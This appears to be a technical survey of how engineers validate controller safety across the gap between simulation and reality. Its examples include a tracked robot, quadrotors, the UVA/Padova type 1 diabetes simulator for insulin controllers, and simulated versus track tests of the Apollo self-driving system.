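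The gap they were closing also matters for the 2016 experiment. That policy relied on the height of the terrain 20 cm ahead, which the real robot also read from a laser map. Even with perfectly pessimistic masses and friction, a simulator could still pass an unsafe policy if the real map gave a different height from the simulated one, so that the flippers moved at the wrong moment. The artificial noise that Pecka and colleagues recommended may not help, because a hole in a map behaves differently from noise.

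In 2018, the simulation still included safety rules. A planner searched for trajectories that stayed within limits on acceleration, pitch and roll and kept fragile parts clear of the surroundings. The policy then learned to imitate those trajectories. The group chose the policies that scored best in simulation and tested them on real obstacles. They did not claim that the simulator was cautious or use it to veto individual policies before real runs.

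| Iteration | Score in simulation (out of 8) | Score on the real robot (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.16 | 3.37 |
| 5 | 5.95 | 4.99 |
| 6 | 6.20 | 5.31 |
| 7 | 6.82 | 5.93 |

The real scores were lower each time. The two columns are only roughly comparable, because the obstacles were similar but not identical and the real test gave half marks for runs with minor problems. Still, the policy from iteration 5 scored 74% of the maximum in simulation and zero going up the real stairs, where all three attempts failed. The scores do not show whether the robot failed by not finishing or by doing something unsafe.

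The group stopped after seven iterations. In total, they had used about 35 minutes of real driving, 15 to collect data and 20 to test policies. A person followed the robot throughout the tests to prevent the worst consequences of any unsafe action.

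## Safety margins measured from the gap between simulator and robot

Pecka and colleagues assumed that their simulator was cautious. Engineers can instead run the same policies in the simulator and on the robot, measure how far the two diverge, and set a safety margin from the result. Deciding which differences to count is difficult, because a margin that covers all of them may rule out every policy. *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers for Systems* (Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to keep the margin as small as safety allows.

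Each task has an avoid set, such as obstacles or a ceiling, and a reach set, where the machine must be at given times. The engineer has a model with known equations and doesn't know the machine's own equations, but can run the machine and record its path.

### Enlarging the obstacles

Write $\xi_M(t)$ for the model's state at time $t$ and $\xi_S(t)$ for the machine's. The standard simulation metric is the largest distance between the two at any time, in any environment $e$ and under any controller $u$:

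$$d_{\text{std}}=\max_{e}\,\max_{u}\,\max_{t}\,\|\xi_S(t)-\xi_M(t)\| .$$

The engineer enlarges every obstacle by $d_{\text{std}}$, shrinks every target region by the same amount, and tests controllers in the simulator on this stricter task. If the simulated path stays more than $d_{\text{std}}$ away from an obstacle, and the robot never strays further than $d_{\text{std}}$ from the simulated path, the robot cannot touch the obstacle. The same reasoning applies to the target. The test is therefore cautious for every environment and controller included in the maximum.

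The margin is often too large because it counts every difference between the model and the machine as dangerous. In the earlier example of a vehicle braking from 10 m/s, a model with a friction coefficient of 0.6 stops in 8.5 m, while the real vehicle, on a road with a coefficient of 0.8, stops in 6.4 m. The standard metric therefore moves the obstacle 2.1 m closer, even though the engineer needs no margin because the vehicle always stops sooner than the model. The margin can also be too large because the maximum includes controllers that crash in the model, which nobody would put on the machine.

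### Counting only the harmful differences

Ghosh and colleagues call their alternative SPEC, for specification-centric simulation metric. It uses only those pairs of environment and controller for which the model completes the task and the machine fails. For each such pair, the engineer takes the model's clearance, which is the closest the simulated path came to an obstacle or to leaving the target region. SPEC is the largest of these clearances:

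$$d_{\text{spec}}=\max_{\substack{(e,u):\ \text{model safe,}\\ \text{machine unsafe}}}\ \min_t\ \min\{\operatorname{dist}(\xi_M(t),A),\ \operatorname{dist}(\xi_M(t),R^c)\},$$

where $A$ is the avoid set and $R^c$ is everything outside the reach set. If there are no such pairs, SPEC is zero.

A margin as large as a pair's clearance makes the model reject that pair, so a margin equal to the largest clearance is enough to reject every falsely accepted pair. Ghosh and colleagues prove that no smaller margin is enough if the same margin must be used in all environments.

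In the braking example with a real friction of 0.8, SPEC is zero. If the real friction is 0.5, the vehicle needs 10.2 m to stop, and the model wrongly passes policies that brake between 8.5 m and 10.2 m from the obstacle. Both metrics then give a margin of 1.7 m, so using SPEC does not reduce the margin in this case.

### How many runs the margin needs

Nobody can test every environment and controller, so Ghosh and colleagues estimate the margin by scenario optimisation. This method replaces a requirement on infinitely many cases with the same requirement on a random sample, and then bounds how often a new case will violate the answer. The engineer draws $N$ pairs, runs each on the model and the machine, and keeps the largest clearance from the failures. If

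$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac1\beta+1\right),$$

then with confidence $1-\beta$, at most a share ε of newly drawn pairs would need a larger margin. For ε = 1% and β = one in a million, that takes 2,964 runs. The formula is generous for a problem with only one unknown number. The probability that $N$ independent draws all miss a group making up a share ε of the pairs is $(1-\epsilon)^N$, so 1,375 runs would be enough.

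The share ε refers to all pairs drawn, including those the stricter test rejects. If only one pair in ten passes that test, a guarantee of 1% allows up to 10% of the passed pairs to be unsafe. To bound the failure rate among accepted policies, an engineer has to divide ε by the share of pairs that pass.

### What the smaller margin gained

The "real" machine was itself a simulation in all of Ghosh and colleagues' examples. The table gives the margins for the examples where they compared the two metrics.

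| Example | Standard metric | SPEC |
|---|---|---|
| Toy system with two variables | 0.43 | 0 |
| Quadrotor, model with too little thrust | 0.50 | 0 |
| Quadrotor, model with too much thrust | 0.49 | 0.10 |

In the toy system, a controller has to bring the state to within 0.5 of a target. The standard margin shrinks that radius to 0.07, leaving 2% of the disc's area. SPEC keeps the full radius because the model's only error affects a variable that stays at zero in the real system.

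The quadrotor must stay between 0.5 m and 2.5 m above the floor for one second. When the model overstates the thrust, the standard margin leaves an allowed band about 1 m high, while SPEC leaves 1.8 m. Ghosh and colleagues also plot the starting heights and speeds from which some controller can keep the quadrotor safe. This certified region is much larger with SPEC for both versions of the model, but they give no percentage.

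For the standard metric, the quadrotor figures come from controllers that are safe in the model. Sampling from all possible control sequences instead gave only 0.30. That is too low by at least 0.19, because the maximum over all sequences cannot be smaller than the maximum over some of them. Random sequences seldom produce the large gaps, and a sampled margin is unreliable for controllers that the sampling seldom produces.

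In the last example, a simulated car had to stay within 0.5 m of the centre of its lane while another car drove ahead of it. The car failed in 445 of 2,964 scenarios, and SPEC came to 0.34 m, so the model must stay within 0.16 m of the centre. Ghosh and colleagues traced the failures to the camera software. For example, when the other car hid the right-hand lane marking, the software misidentified the remaining lines and steered the car out of its lane. The model contains no camera, so varying its parameters would not have revealed this fault. A measured margin can cover a mechanism missing from the model, provided the mechanism's effects appear in the sample.

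Measuring SPEC requires letting the machine fail. On a real road, the same experiment would have involved 445 lane departures. Ghosh and colleagues suggest raising the margin after each failure and then running only controllers that pass with the raised margin. In the car example, which has one controller per scenario, this would give the same final margin, and the only failures left would be those with a larger clearance than any earlier failure. If the 445 clearances came in random order, there would be about seven such failures. Seven crashes may be tolerable for a cheap drone, but probably not for a car.

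SPEC applies only to the control scheme, range of environments and task for which the engineer measured it. The proof does not cover controllers outside the set that the engineer sampled, and a new task requires a new measurement. The standard metric does not depend on the task, so engineers can reuse it for new tasks, which partly offsets its larger margin.

### Measuring the gap one step at a time

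In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured a safety margin without making the robot fail, by comparing the robot with a model over single time steps without obstacles. They modeled the robot as a unicycle, which has only a position and a heading and responds to a commanded forward speed and turning rate.

The team drove the robot to random positions, gave it a random command at each, and recorded how far its state one model step later was from the model's prediction. They used the largest error as the sim-to-real gap. They then added a random disturbance of up to that size to every simulator step, and tested at least ten sets of controllers in random obstacle courses until they found one with a success rate of at least 99%, at 95% confidence.

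The experiments used two platforms. One was the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory of small wheeled robots, where the controller also had to avoid three moving robots. The other was a four-legged robot with its own walking controller. On both platforms, the controller went from simulation to the real course without any tuning.

| | Robotarium | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Real measurements used to set the gap | 600 | 100 |
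| Share of steps within the gap, at 95% confidence | at least 99.5% | at least 97% |
| Real test runs, all successful | 40 | 10 |
| Failure rate still compatible with those runs, at 95% confidence | up to 7% | up to 26% |

For the Robotarium, Akella and colleagues collected 2,400 measurements, and the gap calculated from the first 600 exceeded 99.5% of all 2,400. The statistics therefore worked as they should, and 50 successful runs without tuning is a good result. But the guarantee is weaker for a whole run, which could take up to 200 model steps, than for a single step. If steps were independent and exactly 97% of them stayed within the gap, the four-legged robot would complete 200 steps without leaving it only about 0.2% of the time. At 99.5%, the Robotarium would do so 37% of the time. Leaving the gap for one step rarely causes a crash, which may be why the robots did so well, but the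 proof does not cover those steps.

The disturbance is also milder than it looks, because the simulator draws a new one independently at every step. Independent random errors partly cancel, so over 200 steps they add up to roughly 14 times a typical error. A robot with the same one-step gap could instead drift left at every step, and it would accumulate 200 times its one-step error unless the controller corrected it. A cautious simulator would search for the worst sequence of disturbances within the gap, as the worst-case method does with parameters.

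Trying several controllers and keeping one that passes requires a statistical correction, as Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) show in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*. If ten controllers all fall short of 99%, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Akella and colleagues could have guarded against this by running about 530 simulated scenarios per controller instead of the roughly 300 that a single test requires. Their final controllers probably did not pass by luck, because the guarantee held when the team later ran them in 20,000 simulated scenarios.

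The gap applies to states and commands drawn in the same way as the measurements, but a new policy may visit them in different proportions. If it visits no combination of state and command more than ten times as often as the sampling did, the share of steps outside the four-legged robot's gap can rise from 3% to at most 30%. The measurements give no bound for a policy that visits combinations absent from the sample, such as walking faster than the 0.15 m/s limit on commands. A simulator validated with one policy may therefore not be valid for another, a problem that also affects simulated driving tests.

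### Putting the uncertainty inside the model

Ghosh and colleagues keep the model unchanged and move the obstacles. Engineers who want a reachset-conformant model instead add the margin to the model as uncertainty. In the simplest version that *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* describes, the engineer gradually enlarges the disturbances until the model's reachable set contains every measurement. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) formulates this as an optimisation problem that minimises the total size of the reachable sets, summed over time and all tests, while keeping every measurement inside them.

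Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, solve a version of this problem for nonlinear models. They keep the physical equations fixed and look for a list of half-widths α, one for each way in which the real system may deviate. For a pendulum there are five: the starting angle, the starting speed, the torque, a disturbance and the sensor noise. The method solves

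$$\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\ \gamma\alpha \quad\text{subject to}\quad d^{(m)}=M^{(m)}\beta^{(m)},\quad |\beta^{(m)}|\le H\alpha \quad\text{for every recording } m .$$

Here $d^{(m)}$ is how far recording $m$ deviated from the model's prediction, and $\beta^{(m)}$ is a set of disturbances that would explain the deviation. The matrix $M^{(m)}$ describes how disturbances affect the output, and $H$ applies the half-widths at every time step. The weights γ are larger for disturbances that enlarge the reachable set more. The solver finds the least uncertainty that can explain every recording. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly, and Lützow and colleagues report solving most of their examples in seconds. Since $M^{(m)}$ comes from a linear approximation of the equations, they add an allowance for the approximation error.

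Scenario optimisation again provides the guarantee. With $n$ recordings and $d$ half-widths, the model covers a new recording with an average probability of at least

$$1-\frac{d}{n+1}.$$

Each extra way for the model to be wrong therefore requires more data for the same guarantee. Lützow and colleagues tested the method on measurements from a KUKA KR300, a large industrial robot arm with six joints. Giving each input its own half-width would have required at least 24 half-widths, and 200 recordings would then guarantee only about 88% coverage. The researchers used seven instead, which raises the guarantee to 97%. In 50 repetitions, the models covered about 98% of the recordings not used to fit them.

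Each recording covered five time steps of 0.1 s, so the 97% applies to about half a second of motion, not a whole job. Lützow and colleagues also filtered out fast changes in the signals before fitting the model. The filter could remove a short, hard impact of the kind that worried Pecka's team, and the guarantee would then not cover it.

On a simulated quadrotor, the method covered at least 90% of new cases in all 50 repetitions. Two alternatives that set aside part of the data for calibration fell below 90%, one in up to 12 repetitions and the other in up to 16. One of these alternatives, which puts a simple box around the prediction errors, also produced sets about 30% wider.

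Reachset conformance checks each moment separately, so it is not enough for requirements that link different moments. Suppose a single push moves a pendulum either left or right, and it then stays there. The reachable set contains both positions at each of the next two moments, so it allows a path that goes left and then right, which never happens. Trace conformance is stricter and requires the model to reproduce each recorded path as a whole. For the simulated pendulum and quadrotor, models fitted only for reachset conformance reproduced none of the new paths, even though their reachable sets were nearly the same size as those of models fitted for trace conformance.

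Putting the uncertainty inside the model works better than moving the obstacles because the equations carry it over to new conditions. In the braking example, a margin of 4.2 m was right at 10 m/s but far too small at 15 m/s, whereas a range of friction coefficients gives the right margin at both speeds. This only works if the uncertainty is in the part of the model that is wrong. Suppose the real friction is 0.6, as in the model, but the brakes respond 0.2 s late. At 10 m/s, the vehicle stops in 10.5 m, and the model can match this by allowing friction as low as 0.49. The model's worst-case stopping distance is then too long at 20 m/s and too short at 5 m/s, where it is 2.6 m but the real vehicle needs 3.1 m, so the simulator passes policies that hit the obstacle. Recordings at 10 m/s don't reveal this error because they all fit the model.

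Lützow and colleagues limit their guarantee to new cases from the same distribution as the data, and say that it does not hold under changed operating conditions. A policy that moves the arm faster or lifts a heavier part therefore needs new recordings.

### Bounding the rate of missed dangers

The measurements can also set the threshold of an alarm. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, built a system that warns a driver or operator while the machine is running. It evaluates situations, whereas a certifier evaluates policies, but its missed dangers correspond to a certifier's false acceptances and its false alarms to false rejections.

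A simulator or learned predictor forecasts the next few seconds and gives the situation a safety score, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car. The engineer collects past situations that were dangerous, along with the scores they received, and the system compares each new score with those. With 30 recorded dangers and a target of missing at most 5% of dangers, the system withholds a warning only if the new situation scores as safer than all 30.

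This works because of a counting argument. If the new situation is dangerous and comes from the same source as the recorded ones, each of the 31 situations, counting the new one, is equally likely to have the highest score. The system therefore has a 1 in 31 chance, about 3%, of missing the new danger. In general, the rate of missed dangers is at most $\epsilon+1/(M+1)$, where $M$ is the number of recorded dangers and $\epsilon$ is a setting the engineer chooses. This bound holds however bad the forecast is.

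The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the recorded cases and the new case is equally likely. This is a weaker assumption than independence. Successive moments of one drive resemble each other, for example, but any one of them can still be exchangeable with recordings from other drives. To satisfy the assumption, Luo and colleagues took one trajectory from each scene in their driving data.

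| Test | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, real driving in Boston and Singapore | within the bound | well below 1% |
| Grasping simulated objects, ε = 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Grasping simulated objects, ε = 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Grasping, with random numbers as the safety score | within the bound | 90–95% |

The driving result needed only 50 to 70 recorded dangers. With a bad simulator (last row), the system still misses few dangers, but only because it warns about nearly everything.

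The guarantee is an average over the recordings the engineer might have collected, so the miss rate from any particular set can be higher. With 30 independent dangers, there is about a 21% chance that the resulting system misses more than 5% of dangers. To be 95% confident that a particular system stays within 5%, the engineer needs 59 dangers and the same rule of staying silent only above the highest score. This is still far fewer than the roughly 1.4 million unsafe examples that Rigollet and Tong's bound required for a cap of 1%, mainly because the engineer adjusts only one threshold.

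The guarantee also holds only on average across situations. If one danger in ten occurs in rain, a system could miss half of the dangers in rain and still meet a 5% target, as long as it missed none of the others. Luo and colleagues list a guarantee that holds in any weather as a goal for future work. They also point out that missed dangers may cluster, which matters less to one driver than to a company with a large fleet.

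An engineer could use the same rule to certify policies by recording the simulator's scores for policies that failed on the real machine. But searching for high-scoring policies breaks exchangeability, because the search favors policies whose simulator scores are too high. An unsafe policy found this way has a much greater than 1-in-31 chance of outscoring 30 unsafe policies drawn at random. When conditions change, Luo and colleagues recommend collecting a new data set, which they consider feasible because about 50 dangerous examples are enough. For driving, those examples can come from existing recordings, but for a new robot policy they would be 50 real failures.

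## The diabetes simulator that screens insulin controllers before human trials

An engineer who designs insulin controllers cannot collect 50 real failures to calibrate a safety test, because each failure could make a patient lose consciousness. People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must inject it or wear a pump. An artificial pancreas automates the dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a controller computes the dose, and the pump delivers it.

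Too little insulin damages blood vessels over the years, while too much pushes glucose below about 70 mg/dl. The brain runs mainly on glucose and has only a few minutes' reserve. Insulin from a pump acts with a delay and the controller cannot remove it, so by the time an overdose shows up in the readings, the controller can only stop adding more.

Since 2008, developers have tested insulin controllers on UVA/Padova, a simulator from the Universities of Virginia and Padova. Its makers wanted it to be realistic, which is different from making it cautious.

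### The equations and the virtual patients

Visentin (2016), in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, sets out the equations. They divide the body's glucose into two pools, $G_p$ in the blood and $G_t$ in the slower tissues such as muscle:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\dot G_p &= EGP + R_a - U_{ii} - E - k_1G_p + k_2G_t,\\
\dot G_t &= -U_{id} + k_1G_p - k_2G_t .
\end{aligned}
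$$

$EGP$ is the glucose that the liver and kidneys produce, and $R_a$ is the glucose arriving from a meal. $U_{ii}$ is the constant uptake by the brain and red blood cells, $E$ is the loss through the kidneys when glucose is high, and the terms with $k_1$ and $k_2$ move glucose between the pools. Insulin acts on production and on uptake by the tissues:

$$
EGP = k_{p1}-k_{p2}G_p-k_{p3}X_L,\qquad U_{id}=\frac{(V_{m0}+V_{mx}X)\,G_t}{K_{m0}+G_t}.
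$$

$X_L$ and $X$ are delayed insulin signals in the liver and the tissues. The parameters $k_{p3}$ and $V_{mx}$ set how strongly a person responds to insulin. Other equations describe digestion and the slow passage of insulin from under the skin into the blood. The model has 26 free parameters, and a virtual patient is one set of values for them.

The developers lacked sufficiently detailed measurements from people with diabetes, so they fitted the model to tracer measurements of glucose flows in 204 people without it. The fits gave an average for each parameter and a covariance matrix, which describes how much the parameters vary and which ones vary together. For the diabetic population, the team kept that matrix and shifted some of the averages (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014, *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*). For example, they raised insulin sensitivity for children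 and lowered it for adolescents. They then randomly generated 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The spread among the virtual children is therefore largely an assumption carried over from healthy adults.

The simulator also reproduces real glucose sensor errors, which tend to persist from one reading to the next. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) compared the simulated errors with those of 56 sensors worn by 28 patients. Errors larger than 30 mg/dl made up 2.3% of the real readings and 2.8% of the simulated ones. The team called the sensor model a worst case "in some sense" because they expected smaller errors in supervised hospital trials.

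### What the FDA accepted

Kovatchev and colleagues, who built the simulator, report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted it in January 2008 as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of automatic insulin controllers. In April 2008 the agency allowed a clinical trial of one controller based on simulation alone. The University of Virginia said this cut development time from several years to six months.

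The developers wrote that it was premature to call the simulator FDA-approved, and that "acceptance for certain types of preclinical experiments" was the correct description. Dalla Man and colleagues add that the acceptance covered only single-meal scenarios, for both the 2008 version and its 2013 successor.

The simulator therefore only had to reasonably replace an animal trial, which is much easier than predicting what happens in patients. Kovatchev and colleagues argued that 300 virtual patients would represent the differences between people better than a small group of animals, and allow harsher tests. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* claims that nobody has since used animal experiments to design these controllers. Animal testing continues, though. *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* tested a controller in rats, arguing that no set of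 simulated scenarios covers every disturbance a real device will encounter.

### What a pass and a failure mean

Kovatchev and colleagues warned that good simulated performance does not guarantee good performance in patients. They recommended simulation for testing extreme situations and for discarding bad controllers, and called it a prerequisite for clinical trials.

A cautious simulator satisfies $\hat S(\pi)=1\Rightarrow S(\pi)=1$, so engineers can trust a pass but learn little from a failure. An ideal screening simulator would satisfy

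$$\hat S(\pi)=0\;\Rightarrow\; S(\pi)=0 .$$

The screening simulator would never reject a safe controller, but it could pass unsafe ones. Any controller it rejected would therefore be unsafe, while one that passed would only move on to the next trial. In the earlier example, 300 of the 1,000 policies are safe. If the simulator caught 60% of the 700 unsafe ones, it would reject 420 policies and pass 580, of which 280 would be unsafe.

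| | Cautious simulator | Ideal screening simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 120, all safe | 580, of which 280 are unsafe |
| Rejected | 880, of which 180 are safe | 420, all unsafe |

Nearly half of the controllers that pass the screen are unsafe. That would be unacceptable if the next step were an unattended run, as it could be for a robot, but an insulin controller next goes to a trial, where supervision protects patients from unsafe controllers that the screen passed. In one set of trials that Visentin used, patients spent 22 hours in hospital. Staff took blood every 30 minutes after meals, and every 15 minutes if low blood sugar was occurring or imminent.

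The UVA/Padova simulator is an imperfect screen, but there is some evidence that the failures it predicts also occur in patients. Kovatchev and colleagues used it to test a PID controller, a standard design that computes the dose from the current glucose error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The simulated controller gave too much insulin after meals, which caused low blood sugar a few hours later. A clinical study of a similar controller had already reported the same effect.

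The simulator can also run tests that nobody could run on a person. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a pump that jams at its maximum rate of 150 units an hour, in patients who start at 110 mg/dl. A patient with very low sensitivity to insulin takes more than two hours to reach 70 mg/dl, but one more sensitive than 99% of the virtual population gets there in 37.5 minutes. By then the pump has delivered about 94 units, twice the average virtual adult's daily dose, and much of it has yet to act, so an alarm set at 70 mg/dl would come far too late for that patient.

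### Low blood sugar in real and virtual patients

Those times come from the 2008 equations, which underestimated how often low blood sugar occurs. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) reported in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* that trials of automatic controllers found low blood sugar much more often in patients than in the virtual population. The developers had checked the simulator against recordings of adults in whom doctors deliberately induced moderately low glucose, but that check had not exposed the problem. This error produces false acceptances, because a controller that keeps every virtual patient above 70 mg/dl may let real patients fall below it.

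The 2013 version changed the equation for uptake by the tissues to

$$
U_{id}=\frac{\left[V_{m0}+V_{mx}X\,(1+r_1\cdot \text{risk})\right]G_t}{K_{m0}+G_t}.
$$

The risk term is zero while glucose is at or above the patient's normal fasting level. It grows as glucose falls below that level, then stays constant below 60 mg/dl. The same amount of insulin therefore removes more glucose when glucose is low, as researchers had observed in patients. Dalla Man and colleagues also added glucagon, a hormone that counters the fall by making the liver release glucose.

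| | 2008 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|
| Average fasting glucose of virtual adults | 143 mg/dl | 120 mg/dl |
| Effect of insulin at low glucose | same as at normal glucose | stronger |
| Glucagon | not modelled | modelled |
| Physiologically implausible patients | possible | filtered out |

The change in fasting glucose also matters, because the average virtual adult now starts 50 mg/dl above the hypoglycemia threshold, down from 73 mg/dl. The developers lowered the fasting level because patients in their own trials had a target of around 120 mg/dl.

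To check the new uptake term, Dalla Man and colleagues used data from 32 patients. Doctors had lowered each patient's glucose by 1 mg/dl a minute, down to 50 mg/dl. The team fitted a simpler model containing the term to the readings above 60 mg/dl and predicted the rest. The predictions were lower than the measured values, as the team had expected, because the simpler model left out the body's own defence against low glucose. But a term that was too strong would also have made the predictions too low, and nobody had measured the defence separately, so the result does not show whether the new term has the right strength.

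A broader comparison used 96 glucose traces from 24 adults with diabetes, who ate dinner and breakfast during each of two hospital stays. Visentin gave the same meals and insulin doses to all 100 virtual adults. For each real trace, he looked for the virtual adult whose glucose moved most similarly through the low, normal and high ranges. He also compared the real and virtual distributions of the usual clinical measures. He concluded that the 2013 virtual adults represent a real adult population of similar age.

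Picking the best of 100 matches is a lenient test because it can show that each real patient has a virtual counterpart, but not that low blood sugar is equally common in both groups. The distributions therefore had to be compared too. The virtual adults also received doses recorded in the trial, whereas a controller running in the simulator sets doses in response to the virtual patient's glucose. A small error in the model then changes the next dose, which changes the glucose again, so agreement under recorded doses is only indirect evidence that testing a controller in the simulator would give the right result. The comparison also included no children or adolescents, who make up two thirds of the virtual population.

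### From one meal to a whole day

In the 2008 and 2013 versions, a virtual patient's parameters never change, so the same meal has the same effect at breakfast and at dinner. Dalla Man and colleagues wrote that this makes simulations of several meals unrealistic. Developers ran such simulations anyway, including the 2009 demonstration of the PID controller, which covered three days with three meals each.

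Visentin used measurements from 20 patients to make insulin's effect on the simulator's virtual patients vary within the day. On average, insulin worked less well at breakfast than at lunch or dinner, but the difference was not statistically significant. He sorted the real patients into seven daily patterns and assigned a pattern to each virtual patient. Each pattern had about three real patients, so the estimates of how common each pattern is must be rough. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues describe a later version that includes such variation and a night-time rise in glucose. They consider it valid for a single day.

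*Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* tested its controllers in commercial version 3.2, which lacks the newer physiology's daily variation in insulin sensitivity, and acknowledged that this can limit what simulations of several meals show.

### Learned insulin controllers

Researchers now use the simulator to test controllers produced by learning algorithms. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, a recent example, presents a controller that combines deep reinforcement learning with model predictive control, which plans doses by forecasting their effects. The researchers tested it on 20 of the 30 virtual patients (10 adults and 10 children) in Simglucose, an open-source reimplementation of UVA/Padova. They describe the original simulator as FDA "approved" and highly reliable, a stronger claim than its developers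 made in 2009.

The FDA reviewed the developers' own simulator with its 300 simulated patients, so passing a test in a reimplementation with 30 is weaker evidence that a controller is safe. If a controller is dangerous for one adult in 20, there is a 60% chance that a random group of ten adults includes none of the people at risk, compared with 0.6% for a group of 100. The strength of the evidence also depends on which version's equations the reimplementation uses, because of how the 2008 version treated low blood sugar.

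Training a controller in the same simulator that later tests it can cause simulation optimisation bias. If the simulator understates the harm of large insulin doses, the algorithm can learn a policy that relies on them, and the test may not reveal the problem. A PID controller is much less able to exploit such an error because it has only three numbers, all set by hand. Testing a learned controller in a second, independently built simulator would reduce the problem, though both models could share the same mistake.

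### Good controllers that the simulator may discard

Kovatchev and colleagues acknowledged that their PID controller might have done better in simulation with different tuning. A developer who had tried only the first tuning could have dropped a workable design. None of the work described here measures how often this happens. Rejected controllers never reach patients, and a developer who sees a bad result usually adjusts the design and tries again, so the rejected version goes unpublished.

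The simulator could have falsely rejected some controllers, because the random draws of 2008 could produce patients with impossible physiology and a controller might fail only on one of them. The 2013 version removes such patients with several rules, one of which discards any patient whose parameters lie further from the average than the 95th percentile. That rule may also remove unusual patients who do exist, so it makes false rejections rarer at the risk of more false acceptances. A designer who wanted a cautious simulator would keep the unusual patients and accept the extra rejections.

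Fixed parameters could also hide a controller's strengths. Visentin tested an adaptive controller, which adjusts its own settings as it runs, over a simulated month. It controlled glucose better than one that did not adapt when insulin sensitivity varied during the day. In older versions of the simulator, it would have had much less to adapt to, and a developer might have discarded it as needlessly complicated.

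Developers could partly measure the loss by keeping their rejected controllers and rerunning them whenever a new version of the simulator appears. *Diabetes Technology* reports that simulating one day takes under two seconds, so a day with all 300 virtual patients would take less than ten minutes per controller. A controller that failed in 2008 and passes today may have been wrongly rejected, but a pass in this simulator is weak evidence, so only a clinical trial could confirm that.

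## Simulated driving tests repeated on a real track

Developers of self-driving cars also test them under supervision, usually on a closed track, after simulation and before public use. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) chose test scenarios in simulation and repeated them on a track with a real car, which shows how often an ordinary simulator's results match reality.

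The car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from Baidu. The team tested it in LGSVL, a realistic driving simulator with no deliberate pessimism, and on a track at GoMentum Station in California. In the scenarios, a pedestrian crossed the car's path. The team wrote the scenarios and the safety requirement in a formal language, and a program searched the simulator for test cases. They then drove 23 runs of seven cases on the track.

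| | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe in simulation** | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| **Unsafe in simulation** | 3 | 5 | 8 |

On the track, 93.3% of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe, and 62.5% of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe. Runs that failed in simulation were therefore about nine times as likely to be unsafe on the track as runs that were safe in simulation, which is useful for deciding what to test there. But the simulator was not cautious, because one run that was safe in simulation was unsafe on the track.

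The sample is very small. At 95% confidence, one unsafe run in 15 is compatible with a true rate of 0.2% to 32%, and five unsafe runs in eight are compatible with a rate of 24% to 91%. These ranges assume that the 23 runs were independent, but they covered seven distinct cases, with about three runs each, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The table also contains many more simulated failures than ordinary testing would produce. Suppose instead that 95 of 100 cases pass in simulation and the two rates above still hold. About six of the passed cases and three of the five rejected ones would then be unsafe in reality, so the simulator would miss two thirds of the dangerous cases. This estimate depends on a single unsafe run, but it shows how a simulator can miss most of the dangerous cases even when 93% of the cases it passes are safe in reality.

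All 23 runs used the same controller, Apollo 3.5, so the table classifies scenarios, not controllers. The experiment gives only one result about controllers, a correct rejection, because Apollo 3.5 violated the safety requirement both in LGSVL and on the track. The error rates per scenario also can't be used as error rates per controller. The simulator rejected 3 of the 17 runs that were safe on the track. If it made that error independently in each scenario, a perfectly safe controller would pass ten scenarios in a row only 14% of the time.

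Fremont and colleagues also measured how far the simulated and real paths diverged, using the Skorokhod metric, which lets one path run ahead of or behind the other. A gap of 5 means that the two paths can be matched so that paired points are at most 5 m and 5 s apart. The measured gaps were between 5 and 11. Even 5 m is too large for a safety margin of the kind measured between simulator and robot, because a car that correctly stops 3 m short of a pedestrian would fail.

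### One simulator, opposite errors

Few studies compare the verdicts of simulated and real driving tests. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies of the gap between the two kinds of test. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates (how often a human driver had to take over). According to the survey, making a simulator more realistic does not by itself show that its verdicts agree with physical tests.

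*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) used a small model car to test two controllers on an indoor track with obstacles. The end-to-end controller is a neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The modular controller finds obstacles with a depth sensor, plans a path around them and follows it. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

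The team also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives while software inserts virtual objects into its sensor data, so hitting one does no damage.

| Controller and scenario | Failed in simulation | Failed in mixed reality | Failed in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard obstacles | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
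| Modular, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard obstacles | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
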